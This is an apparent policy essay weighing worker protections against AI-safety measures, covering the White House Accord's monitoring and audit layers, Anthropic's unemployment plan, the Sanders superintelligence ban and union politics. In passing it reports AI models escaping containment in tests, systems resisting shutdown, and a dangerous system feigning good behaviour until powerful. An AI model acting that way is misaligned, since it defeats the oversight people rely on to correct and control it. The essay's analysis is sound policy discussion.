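| Reporting on AI's abilities and job effects | Earlier warning, but no income | Earlier warning of dangerous abilities | Small, as long as details useful to attackers stay secret |
| Outside audits | Almost none, unless auditors also study jobs | Could reveal controls that don't work | Small, unless legislators trade audits for weaker worker protection |
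| Limits on the pace of development | Delay more capable replacements, while existing AI keeps spreading | Could be large if all leading developers comply | Large, because they delay growth and medical advances |
| Limits on the pace of deployment | Spread job losses over more years | Small for models that developers use internally | Moderate, because they delay some growth without making models safer |
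| Unemployment insurance | Replaces part of lost pay for a limited time | Almost none | Small, apart from the cost |
| Retraining | Helps some workers if employers are hiring | Almost none | Small, apart from the cost |
| Taxes on capital or computing | Can pay for support | A tax on computing might slow training slightly | Governments may come to rely on the revenue |
| Shared ownership or basic income | An income that doesn't depend on a job | Might preserve some of people's economic influence | Recipients may gain from faster AI |

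No policy in the table does much for both concerns. Reporting comes closest to helping both cheaply, but it only reveals problems that people then have to solve.

Government review of advanced AI helps workers only if the results are public. In September 2026 the campaign group ARI (2026) published a coalition's letter asking President Trump to release the voluntary framework under which his government reviews the most advanced AI. The process was confidential. Officials could learn from a secret review that a model was dangerous, and might act on it, but a union couldn't use it to prepare for layoffs. A government could keep instructions for an attack secret and still publish which office tasks a model can complete.

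Audits of AI developers don't inherently conflict with workers' interests, but the bargaining over them can create a conflict. A draft House bill of June 2026 would require audits of four leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Unions were among its critics (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would let the federal government block unsafe models, which safety campaigners want, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Brookings (2026) finds that states are starting to lead on AI and work, so overriding their laws could deprive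 workers of protections they are more likely to get from states than from Congress.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's new term for AI of every kind, and doesn't mean AI that exceeds human ability. The two-page document sets out four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

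1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also make sure that models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
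4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

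The Accord is useful in principle, particularly because it covers models during training, before any customer has them. Its weakness is enforcement, since it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. An auditor who finds serious faults may also fear being replaced the next year. Companies could reduce that problem by letting a public body choose the auditor.

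None of the controls Mascellino lists concerns jobs, pay or consultation with employees. The signatories could easily have covered effects on workers by asking auditors to report which tasks a model can finish without help, and how many business customers use it that way. The companies already collect much of this information. Without such a clause, a company could comply with the whole Accord while selling a product that replaced half its customers' clerks.

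The Accord also does not slow AI down. On the day he signed it, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, although 55 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)).

### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

The most detailed recent plan for workers comes from a company that sells their possible replacement. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework for the United States that ties the government's response to the unemployment rate:

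| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, while many workers have to change jobs | Investment accounts, eventually for all working-age adults; wage insurance; training grants; tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; help for the worst-hit industries; payments to people who have used up their insurance or can't find a first job; rules and incentives to slow displacement |
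| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possibly taxes on capital gains or AI use, basic income, and public investment funds that own stakes in AI |

Several of these proposals suit Anthropic. Taxpayers would fund most of the support at the first two levels, while taxes on AI appear only at the third, among ideas the company isn't yet ready to recommend. The investment accounts could hold shares in AI companies, which would create new demand for those shares if the accounts had to buy them. But Anthropic also accepts that governments might have to regulate how fast its customers replace people, which could reduce its sales. It says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it will help pay for the responses it recommends, and it commits $350 million, about two days' revenue at its July rate, to research and fellowships.

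The unemployment rate is easy to measure, but it is a poor trigger for responding to some of the harms AI might cause. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, owners of capital take the whole economic gain and unemployment is 11.9 per cent. That would still fall in the framework's middle tier, because American unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent in 2020 and about 25 per cent in the Depression. If pay adjusted instantly, office workers would earn less but unemployment would hardly rise. Anthropic also advises governments to watch pay and the labour share, but does not say how far either would have to fall before they should act.

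Waiting for 10 per cent unemployment before slowing displacement is also expensive for workers, because losing a job costs them about twice as much in a weak labour market. Slowing displacement would do the most good before the market weakened. Brookings, which doesn't sell AI products, lists "brakes" on automation as one of four kinds of policy, alongside "steers" for employers' choices, "buffers" such as the safety net, and longer-term "shifts". It doesn't present brakes only as a response to high unemployment.

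The investment accounts would help too slowly to replace a lost wage, as Anthropic concedes. An account that starts with $5,000 and grows by 5 per cent a year holds about $6,400 after five years, which is less than seven weeks' pay for someone who earns $50,000 a year.

### What insurance and retraining can do

Unemployment insurance is the best-tested item in the plan. Anthropic cites research on the 2007 to 2009 recession and the pandemic, which found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that nobody has to predict how many jobs AI will destroy, because claims rise with layoffs, whatever the cause.

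The American unemployment insurance system would need repairs first. Many states run it on old computers that struggled with the number of pandemic claims, and some took months to pay emergency extensions. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* says that bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements since 1980. The repairs are worthwhile even if AI never causes mass unemployment, because ordinary recessions will still come.

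Unemployment insurance suits a temporary loss of work better than a permanent one. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that it was not designed to handle large, prolonged disruption or to retrain people. It also tends to miss beginners, the group AI seems to have harmed most so far, because graduates who have never had a job usually lack the earnings record needed to claim. Anthropic's framework would pay such people only once unemployment reached about 10 per cent, though a government could start paying them at any time.

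Retraining has a weaker record. Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government programmes as mixed, but says shorter courses tied to particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly. This makes sense, because those employers have vacancies. If AI took over most office work, a course could still help one clerk get a job ahead of another, but it wouldn't create more jobs.

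Wage insurance covers people who find new work at lower pay. If a clerk who earned $50,000 took a job at $38,000, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay her $6,000 a year for a limited time. American evidence suggests that such schemes can pay for themselves through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. All these measures require a state that can find people and pay them, and only 52 per cent of the world's population has any social protection.

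The Economic Policy Institute published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* on 30 November 2026, as part of a series with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The paper argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need the power to act on that knowledge. Unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. The paper recommends that Congress strengthen bargaining by passing laws such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to organise.

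The AFL-CIO also has an interest here, since stronger bargaining rights would probably bring its unions more members. Still, a union contract can change employers' decisions, while Anthropic's proposal would mostly compensate workers after those decisions had been made. Bargaining also keeps some power with workers, which matters on the combined view. It does much less about a dangerous model inside a laboratory, and it can't protect people who haven't been hired yet. The two plans are compatible, since a government could lengthen unemployment insurance and strengthen unions at the same time.

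### Payments that depend on AI profits

If AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, governments will need to tax capital more to support workers. This could give governments a reason to want AI to advance faster.

Suppose a government taxes $1 trillion of AI revenue at 5 per cent and uses the $50 billion to pay 5 million people $10,000 each. It expects AI revenue to grow by 40 per cent next year. Then safety officials recommend a pause that would keep revenue flat. Accepting their advice would cost the government $20 billion in expected tax income, enough to pay another 2 million people. Ministers who had promised those payments would have a strong motive to find the safety evidence unconvincing.

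Proposals of this kind already have political support. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, collects endorsements of a bill that would use industry money to create an AI Horizon Fund for training and a stronger safety net. The president of the Teamsters, a large American union, praised the bill, and the president of a teachers' union welcomed its "Big Tech tax".

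The conflict is real, but a government can want faster AI without any such tax. The Trump administration already does, and the president of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. A tax might only add to motives that are already strong in Washington, but it could make more difference to voters. Many of the Americans who now think it would be good to slow AI might change their minds if they received a monthly payment that depended on its growth, or if their savings were in AI shares.

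Governments could design payments to weaken this effect. Norway's oil fund invests abroad in thousands of companies, so it would keep earning if Norway stopped drilling. A fund with a broad mix of assets would depend less on AI than one full of AI companies' shares. This is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's suggestion for the investment accounts, which can currently hold only index funds. Governments could also set payments by what people need rather than by what the levy raised that year, and cover any shortfall with other taxes.

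The choice of tax matters for safety too. Anthropic mentions taxes on revenue, computing, and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A revenue tax would miss a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use, because no customers pay for it. A computing tax would cover that model and make training the largest models slightly more expensive. But a tax low enough to raise steady revenue probably wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

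These risks don't justify leaving displaced workers without support. If a government refused to tax AI so that it could judge the dangers impartially, those workers would lose support that the tax could have funded.

### What a pause would protect and delay

A pause in developing more powerful AI, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, would give safety researchers time. It would do less for jobs than its supporters might expect, because employers could keep adopting the AI that already exists. Korinek and colleagues estimate that if development had stopped in mid-2026 and employers had gone on to use AI for everything it could already do, AI would have done about 14 per cent of all tasks. That is more than the 12 per cent in their "substantial" scenario for 2030.

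Limits on deployment would protect jobs more directly. They might require employers to give notice before automating a department, or cap the share of staff they could replace in a year. Anthropic argues that such rules must cover every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to its rivals. The same argument applies to developers and countries. The argument is largely right, though companies can also use it as a convenient reason to wait for legislation.

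Slower progress has costs, and workers would bear some of them. In the substantial scenario, where growth reaches 5.4 per cent a year instead of 2, a one-year delay would leave output in 2030 about 3 per cent lower. Office workers in that scenario see no gain in pay and face higher unemployment. A pause to protect them would also delay pay rises for builders and other workers outside offices.

The number of deaths a pause would cause by delaying medical treatments is harder to estimate. Anthropic says AI could compress decades of scientific progress into years, but Anthropic sells AI, and nobody knows how many lives such progress would save. Suppose, though, that faster AI would bring treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, and that a one-year pause would delay them all by a year. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the pause would save more lives than it loses if it lowers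 the risk of extinction by more than one in 80,000. If the treatments would save 10 million people a year, about a sixth of those who now die each year, the pause would have to lower the risk by more than one in 800.

Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction would find even the higher figure easy to meet, provided that a pause does any good. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would reject a pause in the second case, because even removing the whole risk wouldn't be enough to justify it. Both would have to explain what researchers would do with the year. If nobody learns how to control the next model during the pause, it only delays the danger, and if nobody repairs the insurance system, it only delays the harm to workers.

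Governments can reduce the conflict by limiting particular uses and systems instead of AI as a whole. A rule that slowed the replacement of call-centre staff would not delay any medicines. A limit on training the most powerful general models could exempt narrower systems built for medical research, but it would still delay discoveries that only the most powerful models could make. Some patients would therefore wait longer for treatment in return for a lower risk to everyone.

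## Whether unions and AI safety campaigners can act together

Union bodies and the Future of Life Institute signed the 2026 letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI law, and neither had to give up much to do so. Trying to stop the most advanced AI, or the data centres that run it, would test an alliance more, because some union members would lose work.

### The plan to ban superintelligence

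Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The two unveiled the legislation on 23 September, when it still had no bill number (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

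The legislation would:

- permanently ban superintelligence, along with systems that have dangerous abilities such as resisting a command to shut down
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules
- make companies submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI, and get its approval before releasing it
- punish people who break the bans with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with what Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty"
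- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence

How much a ban on superintelligence would protect jobs depends on how the law defines the term. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. AI that matched people at most office work could replace most office workers, so this definition would prevent much of the job loss that worries people focused on workers' livelihoods now, even if the AI were easy to control. But *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the banned systems as ones that exceed human ability. If that is the final wording, companies could still sell AI that does a clerk's whole job as well as the clerk does. Under either wording, they could probably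 sell a program that only settles insurance claims.

Cappelletti names employees of AI companies as supporters, but no unions. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Even some safety campaigners had reservations. Roll Call reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI gave the sponsors credit but wanted "a more measured approach".

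Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The midterm elections have since improved the Democrats' position, but Trump would still have to sign the bill, and he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### How Sanders connects the ban to jobs

The announcement of the ban hardly touches on livelihoods and does not mention job losses. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, the danger of new biological weapons, and companies' failure to keep their promises to pause.

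Sanders also makes the economic argument. In December 2025 he asked on CNN how people would feed their families and pay the rent "if there are no jobs", as Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders and AOC Want to Pump the Brakes on AI Development* recounts. Three months later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI, until Congress passed a law to protect working families, civil rights and the future of humanity. That condition puts both concerns in one bill. The Senate version went to a committee on 25 March 2026, the day Sanders introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action since.

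In June Sanders introduced a third bill, which would give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, warns that AI and robotics threaten the jobs of "every man, woman and child in America".

The public fund and the ban could conflict. Divided among about 340 million Americans, the fund's $7 trillion comes to some $20,600 each. If banning superintelligence cut the companies' value by a third, each person's share would fall by nearly $7,000, and voters might notice that more than a reduction in a risk they can't see. Sanders could answer that a public with half the shares could also tell the companies to slow down, but that would work only if the people who voted the shares cared more about safety than about the fund's value.

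### Why unions disagree

Data centres have divided American unions more than superintelligence has. Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that electricians, carpenters and plumbers depend on a construction market that is shrinking apart from data centres. Private spending on other non-residential construction was nearly 8 per cent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July. One local branch of the electricians' union in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices because of data centre work.

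North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March. In April it announced an agreement covering construction of a data-centre campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle. Unions whose members build data centres have also led the opposition to moratoriums, in the states and nationally.

The American Federation of Teachers runs a programme with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Sanders presented his moratorium bill, but said last summer that her union did not support a national moratorium. The partnership may have influenced her, but teachers also have less reason than clerks to expect software to replace them soon.

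The Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU) represents clerks. Its president, Tyler Turner, argued in September that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology the centres make possible. He was replying to an official of the Virginia electricians' branch, who had urged people to support data centres if they wanted to keep streaming films and talking to chatbots.

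Both men were defending their members. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" and extreme scenarios, AI raises pay outside offices, while office workers earn less than they would have without it and more of them are unemployed. An electrician who wants AI to spread and a clerk who wants it to stop may both be right about their interests, in which case better information about AI wouldn't bring them together.

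The AFL-CIO includes both kinds of union. Mills Rodrigo says its leaders have been reluctant to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose AI data centres in their area. Its technology institute has worked with the Economic Policy Institute on proposals to strengthen bargaining rights, which every member union can support. Bargaining over how employers use AI is a coherent position, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should build the most dangerous systems.

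Mills Rodrigo adds that many workers' savings now depend on AI, because the valuations of AI companies are holding up the stock market. A crash that caused pension funds to lose money would hurt retired clerks as well as retired electricians.

### The jobs act and the protests against it

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act changes how the federal government approves energy and infrastructure projects. Despite its name, it doesn't provide support for people who lose work to AI. The Senate passed it on 19 November 2026 and the House on 1 December, by 249 votes to 176. Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

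Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, lists the legislation's main changes. Agencies must decide faster on projects from solar farms to gas pipelines, environmental reviews become narrower, opponents have fewer ways to sue, and later presidents will find it harder to withdraw permits. Data-centre developers must pay for their own power, which the sponsors say includes all associated transmission costs (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026)).

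One of those sponsors, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, denies that the law helps data centres at all. His *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) points out that local authorities usually decide where data centres go, so federal permits rarely matter, and estimates that the law will charge them $35 billion over ten years. Blum calls it "very much a data center bill", because a shortage of power is the main obstacle to new ones. Blum's argument is stronger. A company that already has local permission still needs electricity, and the law speeds up the power lines and pipelines that supply it. The charge is also small for the industry, averaging $3.5 billion a year, or about 4.5 per cent of a year's spending on data centre construction at July's rate.

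Whitehouse writes that the AFL-CIO and the building trades strongly support the law because it should create more than 100,000 jobs, mostly for union members. That is a lot of jobs for the building trades, but far fewer than could be lost elsewhere. In the "substantial" scenario, AI displaces about 4 million American workers by 2030, although most of them find other work.

On 6 November about 30 people from groups such as Climate Families, Food & Water Watch and New York Communities for Change protested outside the Brooklyn home of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Speakers said the bill would bring more pollution, higher electricity bills and weaker protection for tribal lands, according to The Indypendent's *New Yorkers Tell Schumer* (2026). On 30 November police arrested protesters at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader (Common Dreams' *'Stop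 BAAJA'* (2026)).

None of the protesters quoted by The Indypendent mentioned job displacement or loss of control over AI. Some campaigners against data centres would also not welcome safety groups. Phillips describes people on the left who oppose data centres because of their water use and emissions, and who think talk of runaway AI is a distraction.

Treating opposition to data centres as a movement against AI is risky. Voters in several places approved local moratoria in November, and Mills Rodrigo thinks the unions are wasting an opportunity to lead this opposition. But a person who objects to a data centre near her home may be satisfied if the company builds it in another state. Moving it wouldn't help a clerk whose job AI threatens or anyone worried about superintelligence, although it would protect her water supply.

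### What each side would have to trade

The choice of demand largely determines who can join an alliance:

| Demand | Building trades | Office workers' unions | Safety campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on data centres | Lose work at once | May slow the spread of AI | May slow the growth of computing power |
| Ban on superintelligence | Might lose some later work | Gain most if it covers AI that matches people | Get one of their main aims |
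| Safety approval before release | Lose little | Gain little | Gain, but not against models kept for internal use |
| Notice and consultation before employers automate | Lose little | Gain directly | Gain little |

A moratorium is the worst choice for a broad alliance. Electricians would have to give up wages this year to protect other people's jobs or to prevent a danger that many of them doubt. Two other demands would be easier to combine. Safety campaigners could support notice and consultation, and unions could support safety approval, without adopting each other's priorities.

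Such a deal would be fragile, as Stix and Maas warned about agreements between people who support them for different reasons. If Congress passed the safety measures first, safety campaigners would have less reason to keep working for the worker protections. Putting both in one bill would help. Sanders' moratorium bill did this in principle by requiring protection for workers and for humanity before construction could resume.

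### Using anger about automation to win a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose a much less cooperative route. They start from an argument by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that safety work could backfire, because preventing small accidents may remove the warnings that would persuade the public to support a ban on advanced AI research. On that view, campaigners might do better to let some accidents happen and then use them to demand a ban.

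Sterri and Skjelbred think this is ethically doubtful and might not work. Companies could explain a small accident as a fault they can fix, while a huge one might come too late. There may also be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. They want campaigners to use job losses instead:

1. AI replaces many workers quickly, or workers come to expect that it will.
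2. They become angry, as the Luddites did when machines threatened their trades in the early nineteenth century.
3. Unions, and perhaps small businesses that also stand to lose, organise across borders.
4. Governments respond with an enforceable international ban on advanced AI research.

The ban would protect jobs, and would incidentally protect humanity from more powerful AI.

The argument depends on automation happening quickly. If it is gradual, governments can calm discontent with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," so they suggest that safety campaigners might, for now, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and basic income.

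They are probably right that warnings about job losses would reach people whom warnings of extinction don't, since messages about jobs did better in both message tests. They may also be right that workers blame themselves, since many people in Seismic's focus groups thought retraining was their own responsibility. But this finding also counts against the plan, because it suggests expecting automation isn't enough to make people organise.

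### Whether the anger would come in time

Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that AI could become dangerous before it displaces enough workers to cause a revolt. They reply that advanced AI needs enormous investment, which investors will provide only if companies keep launching profitable products. They argue that these products would automate work on a large scale before any model threatened humanity's survival.

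Events since then have weakened this reply. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had yearly revenue of about $100 billion, while American unemployment was close to 4 per cent. Companies can evidently make a convincing case to investors without displacing large numbers of workers. Phillips notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their models escaped containment during tests. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mass unemployment to come before a catastrophe. The need for profit doesn't guarantee that order, though none of this shows that a catastrophe will come first.

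Waiting also weakens unions. Suppose 100 clerks at an insurer settle 10,000 claims a week. If they all strike, the insurer settles none. Once software handles 80 per cent of the claims and only 20 clerks remain, a strike stops just 2,000. The workers would be angriest when they had the least bargaining power, though they could still vote.

### Whether workers would want a ban

A ban on more advanced AI would not give displaced workers their jobs back, because employers would keep the software that replaced them. If an insurer has already replaced 300 of a union's 1,000 members, those 300 need an income or a new job. A ban could help the other 700, but only if it came before companies developed AI that could replace them too.

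Compensation is also much easier to get. A single employer can agree to severance pay and a single government can extend unemployment insurance, but an international ban needs agreement among rival states. Union leaders answer to members who have rent to pay, so they would have good reason to accept money now. The presidents of two unions have already praised the bill for an AI Horizon Fund.

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest opposing concessions because they see that concessions could end the revolt, but they don't explain why workers should turn down an adequate offer. The plan might still succeed if governments offered too little, or if people valued their work for more than the pay, as a third of workers did in Jacobs's survey.

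### Whether it is right to use people's distress

Sterri and Skjelbred concede that their strategy is "ethically dubious". They defend it as better than exploiting accidents, because society already allows employers to replace workers with machines. They argue that automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run, and that firms may use it if they follow fair procedures such as giving notice.

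This defence doesn't fit the plan. Automation's harm to workers is easier to justify if nearly everyone later benefits, but Sterri and Skjelbred want the harm to lead to a ban that would prevent many of those benefits. An employer who replaces a clerk doesn't need her to suffer, but someone who opposes her unemployment benefits so that she will become angry enough to protest does, and is using her as a means of getting the ban. If the ban did prevent extinction, she would benefit too, but nobody would have asked her whether reducing that risk was worth losing her income.

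They also consider the danger that sudden unemployment could make skilled people more willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power, or increase tension between states, and so raise the existential risk that the ban was meant to lower. They reply that slowing automation instead probably isn't feasible, since few people will join a coalition before the threat is clear. A ban on deployment alone would let companies keep improving their models in private, and employers might adopt the new systems all at once when it ended. That is a good objection to relying only on limits on deployment, but it isn't a reason to oppose unemployment insurance, which helps people without keeping any AI system out of public view.

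The strategy would also need some safety campaigners to speed up automation while others befriended the unions. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether campaigners could keep this from the public, and the strategy would fail if they couldn't. Publishing the idea has already given union officials a reason to ask whether a safety group that offers support also wants their members to lose their jobs. A group could answer more convincingly if it had backed income support before asking for anything in return.

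### Unions outside the United States

British unions have disagreed with AI safety campaigners mainly over whose concerns count. The signatories of the TUC's letter before the Bletchley summit objected to the exclusion of workers, but they did not object to all work on future dangers. A government can meet much of that complaint at little cost by inviting unions to such summits and adding employment to the agenda, whereas replacing the wages that American electricians earn from data centres would cost billions.

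The British campaigns have still been mostly separate. ControlAI lobbied parliamentarians about AI safety, while the TUC's letter was about harm that AI already does. The government has assigned extreme risks and jobs to separate institutes, so an alliance would have to bring the two subjects together in Parliament. The TUC's letter dates from 2023, though, and British construction unions may come to see data centres as American construction unions do.

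An international ban would need China as well, which is a serious problem for Sterri and Skjelbred's third step. China permits only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls. Chinese workers who lost their jobs to AI could still protest, and their government might fear unrest enough to slow automation. But they couldn't campaign independently alongside foreign unions against advanced AI research, and their government could calm them with income support while the research continued.
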